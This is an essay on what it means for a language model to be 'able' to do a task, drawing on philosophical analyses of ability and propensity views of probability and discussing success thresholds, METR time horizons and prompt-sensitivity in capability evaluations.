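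The new analysis also explains why some questions about ability have two good answers. In *Ability vs. control*, Lucie faces 100 buttons. One disarms a bomb, the other 99 set it off, and she doesn't know which is which. The chance that she can disarm the bomb is 1% if her options are "disarm the bomb" and "don't", but 100% if her options are the individual buttons, because one of them certainly works and she can press any of them.

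The analysis also predicts answers that nobody gives. Jim has ten buttons, one of which turns on the autopilot. If we group his options into five pairs of buttons, trying the pair with the right button gives him a 50% chance of success, so the analysis puts the chance that he can turn on the autopilot at 50%. People accept 10% or 100%, but not 50%. Mandelkern suggests dividing options either as coarsely or as finely as possible, but admits that this is vague.

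When a seed fixes a language model's output, the seeds are like Lucie's buttons. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of runs. If each seed is a separate option, the model can almost certainly solve the problem, because there are so many possible seeds that some should lead to a correct answer. If the only option is to run the model with whatever seed comes up, the chance that it can solve the problem is 10%. The 10% figure is normally the useful one, because the operator has to run the model to find out which seeds work.

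### Promising what is left to chance

Philosophers of free will raise a related worry, that nobody is able to do something if it is a matter of chance whether they do it. Peter van Inwagen has pressed this worry even though he thinks that free choices can't be determined in advance. *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories* (Speaks 2009) sets out one of his arguments. Suppose that nothing determines whether Alice will lie or tell the truth, and that God rewinds the universe to the moment before she speaks and replays it thousands of times. She lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. Before replay 5,087, it seems random which she will do. But the original run was no different from a replay, so what she did then was also random, and hardly free.

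We can rerun a language model from the same prompt, though we can't return a person to an earlier state. If some runs succeed and others fail, the same question arises about whether the successes can be credited to the model.

Van Inwagen gives a second argument in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). He imagines knowing that it is undetermined whether he will keep a friend's secret, and that there is a real chance he'll reveal it. He then isn't in a position to promise to keep quiet. But if he believed he was able to keep quiet, he would be in a position to promise that, because it is hard to see what else he would need. So he shouldn't believe he is able to keep quiet. Van Inwagen's *A Promising Argument* (2012) returns to the idea that someone who thinks a future choice is undetermined can't properly promise to make it.

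Kittle (2021), in *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of ‘Able’*, answers with a story about Ron, who is in hospital, partly paralysed, after an attack by his archenemy. When Ron tries to move his arm, it is undetermined whether it will move, with about a 10% chance that it does. When his enemy comes to taunt him, Ron tries to hit him and, to his own surprise, strikes him dead, which Kittle supposes had about a 4% chance. Ron is responsible for killing him, not just for trying. Kittle concludes that Ron was able to kill him in whatever sense responsibility requires, although he could never have promised to.

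Kittle thinks the ability to refrain does have to be reliable. We can blame Ron for the killing because he could easily have left his arm where it was.

The weak step in van Inwagen's argument is from believing that you are able to do something to being in a position to promise it. Alfred Mele, in *Agents' abilities* (2003), distinguishes a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability associated with promising. Kittle reports Mele's suggestion that even someone who succeeds 98% of the time may not be in a position to promise success if the failures have internal causes, such as tiny muscle spasms.

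The Agentive Thesis supports the same conclusion. If van Inwagen has a 60% chance of keeping quiet when he tries, there is a 60% chance that he is able to. That is too low for him to promise to keep quiet, but it doesn't show that he is unable to. Similarly, a company whose model succeeds in 98% of runs can't honestly guarantee that the next run will succeed, though it very probably will.

### The next run and problems of that kind

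Applying the Agentive Thesis to language models raises the question of who does the trying. Mandelkern considers the sentence "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds". If the cord has a 30% chance of snapping under that load, the sentence seems to have a 70% chance of being true. Here the person loading the elevator does the trying, not the elevator. By contrast, "This black hole is able to absorb that galaxy" involves nobody's efforts, and seems to mean only that the black hole could physically absorb the galaxy.

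A language model given a task is more like the elevator. We can count the user's running it on the task as the attempt, and leave open whether the model itself tries. The probability that "The model can solve this on the next run" is true then equals the success probability *p*. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, so the best estimate of the probability that it can do so on the next attempt, under the same set-up, is 30%, with a wide margin of error.

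As with Ginger, this isn't the chance that the model will carry out the attack. If there were a one-in-five chance that anyone would run it on the task, the chance of a completed attack would be 6%. If a run succeeded, Mandelkern and Boylan would both accept that the model was able to complete the attack on that run.

"The model can complete attacks like this" is a claim about a general ability, and a 30% success rate doesn't make it 30% likely to be true. Suppose a tester knows that the success rate *p* is exactly 0.3 on every network of this kind. She doesn't know whether the next run will succeed, but she would learn nothing about the general claim from more runs. She only has to decide whether succeeding three times in ten is enough to count as "can".

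Real testers are usually in the opposite position, since they may know *p* fairly well for one task but have little idea how it varies across similar ones. Boylan mentions a proposal that a general ability claim is a specific ability claim with "generally" in front, so that "The model can complete such attacks" means roughly "Generally, when someone runs it on such an attack, it can complete it". Repeated successes on one simulated network are weak evidence for the general claim, because other networks may have different defences.

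A general claim also leaves open the conditions under which the model works. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorise a shuffled deck of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. Neither has the stronger ability, and "can memorise a deck" is true of each only in the right conditions. Similarly, one model might solve a set of problems only when it has a calculator, and another only when it has a large token budget. To say which can solve such problems, we have to specify the set-up.

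## Ability as reliable success when trying

Three successes in ten attempts don't settle whether Mythos Preview can carry out network attacks in general, because we still have to decide what success rate is high enough. Some philosophers define ability partly by how often an agent succeeds. On this view, roughly, an agent can do something if it succeeds in enough of the possible cases in which it tries.

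### Succeeding in enough cases

Romy Jaster defends a view of this kind, the "success view", in the book *Agents' Abilities* (2020). It holds that someone can do X if they do X in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. For example, a darts player who hits the bullseye in 60% of the relevant situations where she aims for it can hit it, provided 60% is sufficient. Susie's success rate of 0.1% is too low by any ordinary standard.

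Jaster objects that the older analyses can't account for degrees of ability, such as one player being better than another. On the existential analysis, one successful situation is enough, and on the simple conditional analysis, success either would follow an attempt or wouldn't. The success view allows for degrees because it uses proportions, and 60% is more than 20%. On this view, context determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is sufficient. The 60% player may be right to say "I can hit the bullseye" in a pub and wrong to say it to the coach of a professional team.

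There also have to be some relevant situations in which the person intends to act. Lehrer's man with the aversion to red sweets can't form the intention to take one, so there would be no situations in which to calculate his proportion of successes. Jaster extends the view to abilities that don't require an intention, such as smelling and digesting, so we can apply it to a language model without deciding whether the model intends anything.

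Proportions are hard to define when there are infinitely many possible situations, as there are for a dart throw. This is easier for a language model with a fixed prompt and settings, because the proportion of successful runs is the success probability *p*. But for a general ability, the situations also include different prompts and tasks. The sampler doesn't determine how much weight each of those should get, so whoever makes the capability claim has to choose the weights.

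Malte Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* (2021) gives chance a smaller role. On Willer's account, Mary can hit the dartboard if some action available to her guarantees that she hits it. An action is available to her if people judge that she understands well enough how to bring about the result, and they usually judge this by asking whether she would have a good chance of succeeding if she tried. Her chance of success therefore affects which actions count as available, but it isn't part of what "can" means. What counts as a good chance can vary with the speaker's standards, as Jaster's sufficient proportion does.

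The two accounts can disagree when someone has a good chance but no skill. In Willer's raffle example, an entrant can easily pick a ticket but can't just pick a winning one. If 90% of the tickets were winners, anyone who tried to pick a winner would succeed in 90% of cases, which seems sufficient for the ability on Jaster's view. Willer could still deny that the entrant can pick a winner, because the entrant has no idea how to do it. If Willer is right, a high success rate is good evidence of an ability but isn't the same as having it.

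### Three requirements for models

Harding and Sharadin face the same problem in their account of what models can do. They start from three requirements, which they illustrate with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

The first is reliability, which UNIFORM, the random token generator, lacked. Kevin might judge one vase correctly by luck, so we would want to see him judge many. In general, the more reliably a model does X, the stronger the evidence that it can do X.

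An account of ability should also separate competence from performance, a distinction from linguistics. If Kevin does badly in a dark room, he hasn't lost his skill at judging vases. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another that includes worked examples, although its weights are the same. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the prompt has changed how well the model performs without changing its ability.

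Their last requirement is that successes shouldn't be coincidental. Kevin might have memorised the label on every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by condition when the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Models do both. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples designed to make those rules fail. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard collection of questions about cause and effect.

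Harding and Sharadin think that people who build models usually work with a simple idea of ability, on which a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. That meets the first two requirements but not the third, since a model that has memorised the answers is perfectly reliable. They therefore add a condition about trying:

A model M can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across queries, M reliably succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

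A query is one instance of the task, such as a pair of numbers to add. The background conditions again include the prompt and the sampling settings. "Trying" is their shorthand for producing an output that is best explained as directed at X, and they don't claim that models try the way people do. A model can try and fail, because an output can be directed at addition and still be the wrong sum.

### A test for trying

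Harding and Sharadin propose testing whether a model is trying to do X by changing its input in two ways. If it is trying, its output should change when the query changes but stay the same when only the wording changes.

Their example is a model that answers "What is 23 + 34?" with "57". If it is adding, its reply should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would give the same reply about 24 and 34, so it isn't adding. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57, its reply would probably change if the tester wrote "plus" for the plus sign, which doesn't affect the sum.

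This test works well for a model that always gives the same reply to the same input, but it is less reliable when replies are sampled. Suppose a model adds correctly on 60% of runs and makes scattered mistakes on the rest. After a correct reply, the tester rewords the question three times. The chance that all three new replies match the first is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the tester would usually conclude that the model wasn't adding when it was. The problem is worse for longer outputs, because a model rarely writes the same proof twice in the same words.

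A natural repair is to compare distributions of final answers over many runs. If the model is adding, the most common answer should change from 57 to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and the distribution should stay roughly the same when only the wording changes. The repaired test still rules out both fake adders, the one that always answers 57 and the one that picks a random number from 50 to 60, because their distributions don't depend on the numbers in the question.

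Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the text also changes the query, so no irrelevant change is available. Testing outputs also cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, as understanding and a very good imitation of it might. In such cases, they suggest looking at what the model computes internally.

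### Which runs count

The definition leads to a procedure for testing models:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and run the model on every query under each set.
3. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, to each output, and discard the outputs that fail it.
4. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it can do X. If there is none, conclude that it can't.

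Discarding outputs makes sense when a model refuses a request. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries to produce, say, hate speech, not how well it would do if it tried. Counting refusals as failed attempts would therefore make a model look incapable of something it can do. They use the same distinction to sort prompting methods. Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it does.

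But discarding outputs can also inflate the result. A model might attempt only the ten easiest of 100 problems and solve nine of them. Its success rate when trying is 90%, but someone who gives it all 100 problems gets nine solutions. Leaving aside accidental successes, the two figures are related by

Pr(success) = Pr(tries) × Pr(success | tries)

which here is 10% × 90%, or 9%. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims based on a narrow range of attempted queries, and they recommend reporting how often a model tries when people care about what it will do in practice. Publishing both factors would prevent most misunderstandings. A customer is entitled to count a refusal as a failure, even if a philosopher isn't.

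A subtler bias arises when the test for trying discards failures more often than successes. One example is the model that adds correctly on 60% of runs and otherwise gives an arbitrary number. A tester rewords each question once and keeps the first answer only if the second matches it. Out of 100 first answers, about 60 are right, and about 36 of those match. The 40 or so wrong answers almost never match, because the mistakes are scattered. The tester therefore keeps about 36 answers, nearly all correct, and reports a success rate near 100%. Choosing the test in advance wouldn't remove this bias, but comparing distributions would, because it shows that the model is generally adding. All 100 runs then count as attempts, and the success rate is about 60%.

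At the extreme, developers might train a model so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin agree that the training would seem to have removed the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. To fix this, they suggest the act conditional analysis, which requires that some action leading to X be available to the agent. They propose that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. That is sensible, but it means the overall probability of the behaviour matters after all.

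### Finding conditions that work

The definition requires a model to succeed only under *some* background conditions. This is fair to models that need unusual prompts, and Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing two models under the conditions that suit each of them best. Their requirement that the model try to do the task is meant to rule out cheating, such as a prompt that contains the answer.

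Defining ability as reliable success when trying doesn't rule out luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem of some kind, whatever the prompt. A tester tries 20 prompts on ten problems each, looking for one that gets at least eight right. Each prompt has about a 5% chance of doing that well, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about two in three. The tester would then report that the model is 80% reliable with the right prompt. To avoid this mistake, the tester should run the winning prompt again on new problems.

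Harding and Sharadin also treat the random seed as a background condition, which allows a more extreme version of the same mistake. If a model solves each of ten problems on one run in ten, the chance that a given seed solves all ten is one in ten billion. But there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit seeds, so roughly two billion of them should solve all ten. With 100 problems, almost certainly no seed would solve them all. "Reliably across queries" therefore has to mean across a large number of queries, including some that weren't used to choose the conditions.

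A claim that a model *can't* do something is true only if the model fails under all conditions, and a tester can try only a few. As a shortcut, Harding and Sharadin suggest giving the model a little extra training on the task. If it then succeeds, it probably had the ability already, and nobody had found the prompt that brought it out. If it still fails, the claim is better supported, though not proved.

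For many purposes, it doesn't matter what a model can do under the best conditions. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can change the prompt but nothing else. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with "deployment-specific" abilities, for which the tester holds fixed whatever the user can't change. If a perfect filter blocked every piece of hate speech a model wrote, the model would keep its general ability to write hate speech but lack the deployment-specific one.

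### Where a threshold might come from

Jaster's "sufficient", Willer's "good" and Harding and Sharadin's "reliably" have no numerical threshold. Harding and Sharadin say that the threshold depends on the capability. One way to set a number is to ask when an attempt is worth making. The following calculation is only an illustration, and none of these philosophers proposes it.

Let *B* be the benefit of a success, *L* the loss from a failure, and *C* the cost of making an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. With success probability *p*, the average gain from an attempt is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*. This is above zero exactly when

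*p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

Let *B* be 100 and *C* be 1. If a failure does no damage, so that *L* is 0, an attempt is worth making whenever *p* is above 1%. A mathematician whose software can check proofs is in roughly this position, since a bad proof can be discarded. If *L* is 900, as when a faulty update takes a company offline, the same model would need a *p* above 90.1%.

The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If an employee could do the job for a net gain of 60, the model has to beat 60 rather than zero. With *L* at 0, that raises the threshold from 1% to 61%. For dangerous capabilities, success causes the harm. A safeguard that costs 1,000 and would prevent a harm of 10 million is worth having if the chance of that harm is above one in 10,000. This helps explain why safety testers say "can" at success rates that customers would not accept.

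If "can" depends on context, a change in costs can change what a model can do, even if the model stays the same. Suppose electricity became more expensive and *C* rose from 1 to 2. The threshold for the mathematician would rise from 1% to 2%, and a model with a success probability *p* of 1.5% would lose an ability. This may seem odd, but a good reply is that *p* stays at 1.5%, and the price of electricity affects only whether that is enough for the mathematician's purposes. Similarly, whether a man is tall enough for a basketball team depends on the team, but his height doesn't. The reply works best if people state *p* and the threshold separately, so that others with different costs can draw their own conclusions.

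### Thresholds of 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, states its success thresholds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long people typically take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours for such a task.

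METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR computes a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a falling S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

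In the calculation above, if attempts take few resources, a 50% threshold suits someone for whom a failure does about as much harm as a success does good, and an 80% threshold suits someone for whom a failure does four times as much harm. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model: the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. If the curve has the standard logistic shape in the logarithm of human time, those two points imply a 90% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

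METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So the measure is little help to anyone who needs near-certain success, though METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

The 50% also isn't the success probability on any particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so "it works half the time" describes most of these tasks poorly. Even the consistent results are uncertain with so few runs, because six successes in six attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability as low as 54%.

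Newer models have much longer horizons, which METR has trouble measuring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of long tasks and to guesswork about how long people would need for them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't give reliable figures above 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

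Errors in the human times affect the two thresholds differently. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting these errors might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both corrections are very uncertain, and either could be zero. If both are right, the ratio between the two horizons is about 40% smaller than in the published figures, so part of the apparent unreliability on long tasks comes from measurement error.

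Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this flat stretch, where a small change in its success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. The 90% and 99% horizons derived from the logistic curve are even less reliable.

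Companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents are close to the threshold if "can" requires 50% success, but far from it if "can" requires 80%. Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that they reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting in their favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The equivalent figure for Google is about nine minutes.

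Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. There is a real gap between the chart and such work, but METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the chart can be accurate for those tasks and still be a poor guide to others. Success also varies by type of work within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models, so the claim that the agents can do research tasks is too broad at either of METR's thresholds.

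### Impossible, transitional and feasible tasks

Much lower thresholds are common in research on training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) divides tasks into three regions by a model's success probability, *p*. A task is effectively impossible if *p* is below about 2.3%, feasible if *p* is at least 12.5%, and transitional in between. By this standard, the simulated network attack is feasible for Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts, a rate below both of METR's thresholds.

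Both limits come from sampling budgets. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its success probability is below 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence, by a statistical rule of thumb. The upper limit is 1/8 because a model with that success probability averages one success in eight attempts, which is a common budget. This limit matches the cost-based threshold when failures are harmless and a success is worth eight attempts. Wang and colleagues call tasks at this limit reliably solvable, which is generous because a model with a 12.5% success probability still has a 34% chance of failing all eight attempts.

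"Impossible" is too strong as well. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, well inside the impossible region. Yet with 1,000 attempts, the model would have a 91% chance of solving it at least once. If training raised its success rate on each step to 70%, its chance of solving the whole problem would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which counts as feasible.

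Wang and colleagues tested whether training works like this. They invented problems in four algebraic systems, including one based on an Enigma machine, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations only, rewarding correct answers, and then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became feasible, and the average success rate on those rose to about 60%.

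They take this as evidence that such training gives models new abilities, against researchers who think it only brings out abilities the models already had. The improvement is large and clear, but whether it counts as a new ability depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 12.5%, the trained models can solve problems that they couldn't solve before. On the existential analysis, they could already solve those problems before training, because every correct answer had some probability. The two camps can therefore agree on every success rate and still disagree about whether the models gained a new ability.

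## Success probability as a property of the system

Every threshold for "can" is a threshold on the success probability *p*, so the meaning of a capability claim depends partly on what *p* is. One view, which philosophers call the propensity interpretation of probability, is that *p* is a physical property of the system that produces the successes and failures. The main alternative is that *p* is someone's degree of belief that a run will succeed.

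### Why *p* is not just a frequency

A simpler physical view identifies *p* with an observed frequency. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in three out of ten attempts, so on this view its success probability was 0.3 by definition. Alan Hájek lists the problems with this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The probability of heads would be undefined for a coin that is never tossed. It would be 0 or 1 for a coin tossed once, however fair the coin is, and any coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased.

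If a model's success probability were just its observed success rate, a new model would have no success probability on a task until someone tested it, and ten attempts could never give a *p* of 0.35. Nobody could say that a model had been unlucky in a test, because its success rate in that test would be its success probability.

Some philosophers instead identify probability with the frequency an outcome would approach if the trials went on for ever. This allows the frequency in a short series to differ from the probability by chance, but nobody can observe an endless series. The answer can also depend on the order of the results. If we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the share of even numbers approaches a half, but we can rearrange the same numbers so that it approaches a quarter. Richard von Mises, who defended a view of this type, accepted that probabilities belong only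 to infinite series and concluded that one person's "probability of death" has no meaning. By the same reasoning, it would make no sense to ask how likely a model is to succeed on its next run.

### Popper's experimental arrangement

Karl Popper held a frequency view of probability before he developed the propensity interpretation in the 1950s to make sense of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities to single events, such as a 1/2 chance that a particular radium atom decays within 1,600 years. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, explains that Popper took probabilities to be properties of experimental arrangements, namely their tendencies to produce certain outcomes.

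The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed something similar by 1910, when he compared a die's probability of landing on a given number to a person's habit. But Peirce thought the probability belonged to the die, while Popper thought it belonged to the whole arrangement for throwing it. For language models, the corresponding question is whether the probability of success belongs to the weights or to the whole set-up.

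Popper gave two answers to what the tendency produces: a frequency over many repetitions, and the outcome of a single experiment. Donald Gillies's *Varieties of propensity* (2000) sorts later theories into long-run and single-case versions and defends a long-run one.

On the long-run version, "*p* = 0.3" means that the set-up tends to succeed in about 30% of runs over many repetitions. This tendency is strong, since in 1,000 independent runs the share of successes would be between 27% and 33% about 96% of the time. The 0.3 is the frequency the set-up tends to produce and doesn't measure the strength of that tendency.

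On the single-case version, "*p* = 0.3" means that the set-up has a fairly weak tendency, of strength 0.3, to succeed on this particular run. By 1990, Popper was describing propensities as properties of "the whole physical situation". Hugh Mellor had arrived at objective chances for single events differently in 1971. Rosenthal explains that Mellor started from degrees of belief and identified a chance with whatever in the world makes a particular degree of belief the right one.

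Both versions distinguish *p* from the results of a test. If *p* is 0.3, ten attempts have a 27% chance of producing exactly three successes, a 3% chance of producing none, and a 5% chance of producing six or more. Three successes in ten attempts are therefore evidence about the propensity but do not establish its value.

Gillies objects that single-case claims can't be tested, since a run either succeeds or fails and both results are compatible with a propensity of 0.3. A defender can reply that runs under the same conditions should have the same propensity, so a long series of such runs tests the claim about each one. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the repeatable conditions that the long-run version starts from.

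### The charge of circularity

Rosenthal argues that neither version explains what probability is. Sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. If a propensity were a disposition like solubility, a set-up with a *p* of 0.3 would have to succeed in about 30% of a long series of runs. But it could fail a thousand times in a row, since the probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁵⁵ rather than zero. The frequency would only *very probably* be near 30%, so the account explains propensity in terms of probability, which propensity was supposed to explain. The single-case version has the same problem, because a set-up disposed to succeed on this run would do so only with a certain probability.

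Popper also compared propensities to physical forces and to weights attached to possible outcomes. Rosenthal finds the same circularity in both comparisons. A stronger force would have to be one that prevails with higher probability, and a heavier weight is just a higher probability.

This is a serious objection to propensity as a *definition* of probability. It is a weaker objection to the claim that *p* belongs to the set-up, because we can accept that claim and treat probability as a basic, undefined concept. Rosenthal considers this option and objects that it doesn't explain why propensities obey the laws of probability or why frequencies tend to match them.

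A related complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Christopher Hitchcock, is that we learn little about a property of a coin toss by calling it a "propensity". We can say much more about what the corresponding property of a language model is.

### Why sampled models suit the idea

Testers can inspect the property that gives a language model its success probability. The weights give each token a probability, and the sampler draws tokens using numbers from a generator. If the generator spreads its numbers evenly between 0 and 1, the output frequencies can be calculated from the token probabilities. This replaces an unknown tendency with a mechanism and one assumption, which testers can check. It doesn't break Rosenthal's circle, though, because "spreads its numbers evenly" is itself a claim about probability or frequency.

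The conditions of a model's run are also unusually easy to repeat. Anyone with a copy of the weights can load the same numbers again with the same prompt and settings, whereas a coin wears down and no two tosses have exactly the same force. Rounding can still differ from run to run, and someone testing a company's model over the internet may not know what is running. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, warn that the model behind a commercial name can change during a test unless the tester can fix the version.

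Independent trials are also easier to arrange with a language model. The theorems that connect propensities to frequencies usually assume that trials are independent and alike, which we can only postulate for most natural processes. The operator of a language model can start each run with an empty conversation and new random numbers, then read the software to confirm this. But if a tester mistakenly uses the same seed for ten runs and the software reproduces its outputs exactly, the ten runs provide only one independent trial.

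For short answers, we can compute *p* without any trials. Suppose the answer to a question is 25, and the grader accepts "25" or "twenty-five". The model gives "25" a probability of 0.25, then gives the token that ends the answer a probability of 0.96, so this answer has a probability of 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24. For the other answer, it gives "twenty" a probability of 0.1, then "-five" 0.75, then the ending 0.8, and the product is 0.06. The success probability is the sum of the two, 0.3. If the next ten runs all failed, *p* would still be 0.3.

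Nothing like this is practical for the network attack, because there are far too many possible outputs and each run also depends on how the simulated computers respond. AISI could only estimate *p* from trials. But the same process of scoring and drawing produces both the attack and the short answer, so it would be odd to say that only the short answer has a definite success probability.

### Whether a seeded draw involves chance

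One objection is that a seed usually determines all of a sampler's random numbers. If the seed for the next run is already stored, and nothing else varies, the run is certain to succeed or certain to fail. The propensity would then seem to be 1 or 0, and the 0.3 would describe only our ignorance of the seed.

*Deterministic Chance* (Eagle, 2011) reports that most philosophers probably accept the general principle behind this objection, that chances between 0 and 1 require a world that isn't deterministic. David Lewis is the best known of them. On this view, someone who knew the laws of nature and the whole past of a deterministic world would know everything about its future, so no future event would have a chance between 0 and 1. Eagle also quotes Barry Loewer, who attributes the view to Popper. If that is right, Popper, who founded the propensity interpretation, would have refused to apply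 it to a seeded sampler.

Jonathan Schaffer argues that if an event has some chance of happening, there must be a possible course of events, with the same laws and the same history up to now, in which it happens. Once the computer has stored a seed that leads to failure, no such course of events ends in success.

Eagle's answer starts from ordinary language. "This coin can land heads, but it has no chance of landing heads" sounds contradictory, and so does "This coin can't land heads, but it has some chance of landing heads." The simplest explanation is this principle:

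The chance that X does Y is above zero if and only if X can do Y.

In this principle, "X can do Y" means that X's nature and present circumstances allow X to do Y. This requires more than logical possibility, but it doesn't require control. Eagle's example is Pokey, the world's worst darts player, who throws at random. Pokey has some chance of hitting the board and can hit it in this sense, even if we would hesitate to say he has the ability.

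The principle faces a mathematical difficulty, because an infinitely sharp dart thrown at a board has to hit some point, but its chance of hitting any particular point is zero. Eagle replies that no such dart can exist. The difficulty doesn't arise for language models, because only finitely many outputs fit within a length limit and any output the sampler can produce has a probability above zero.

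"Can" depends on context. Lewis gave the example of someone who has never studied Finnish and says "I can speak Finnish." The sentence is true if we consider only the speaker's ordinary human larynx, but false if we also consider their education. If "has some chance" applies in the same cases as "can", it must depend on context in the same way.

Suppose the stored seed leads to failure. If we hold fixed only the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, the next run can succeed, so it has some chance of success. If we also hold the seed fixed, the run can't succeed and has no chance. Eagle maintains that both statements are objective. Which facts we hold fixed depends on the conversation, but whether those facts allow a success doesn't depend on what anybody believes.

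This also explains why the objection seems so strong. Once someone mentions the seed, we add it to the facts we hold fixed, and it is hard to go back to ignoring it. Eagle quotes Lewis's remark that such a shift isn't an advance towards the truth just because it is hard to reverse.

Eagle acknowledges that his principle can be used to show that a chance is above zero but not how large it is, so it can't establish that *p* is 0.3 rather than 0.6. For a seeded sampler, the number can come from the share of seeds that lead to success, which is as objective as the proportion of red cards in a deck. If *p* is 0.3, about 30% of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit seeds should lead to success. If the seeds behave like independent draws, that share should match *p* to about nine decimal places.

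A deck that is half red gives a 50% chance of drawing red only if someone shuffles it. In the same way, the share of successful seeds gives the chance of success only if the seeds are selected without favouring some over others. If an operator writes one fixed seed into the software, the set-up's *p* is 0 or 1. Computers often get their seeds from hard-to-predict events, such as the exact timing of hardware signals. If a seed came from a quantum device, and quantum events are undetermined, even Lewis could accept a chance of 0.3 until the device produced its number.

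Lewis's view is right for an engineer replaying a recorded run, because the seed is then part of the question. Eagle's view is more useful for people making capability claims, because they hold the model and its settings fixed but want to know about runs whose seeds nobody has chosen yet.

### Which conditions count

If *p* depends on what we hold fixed, we have to decide what to hold fixed. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek illustrates it with his own probability of living to 80. He belongs to many groups, including men, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share of people who reach 80 is probably different in each. It isn't clear that any of these shares is simply *his* probability.

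The single-case version considers Popper's "whole physical situation", so there is only one reference class. That situation includes the seed, so the probability of success is again 0 or 1. The long-run version avoids this because it deals with conditions that someone can repeat while the seed varies. However, someone has to list those conditions, and a different list can give a different *p*.

Li and Ni measured how much the prompt affects the performance of 15 small open models, with up to 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. They used four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options, each with and without two worked examples, for a total of 32 prompt configurations. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and lost to it by 16.6 points with them.

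Pasting two examples above each science question lowered Llama's average score from 88.5% to 67.7%. Llama scored about 89% when the same examples were presented as earlier turns of a chat, so the drop was caused by the format rather than the examples themselves.

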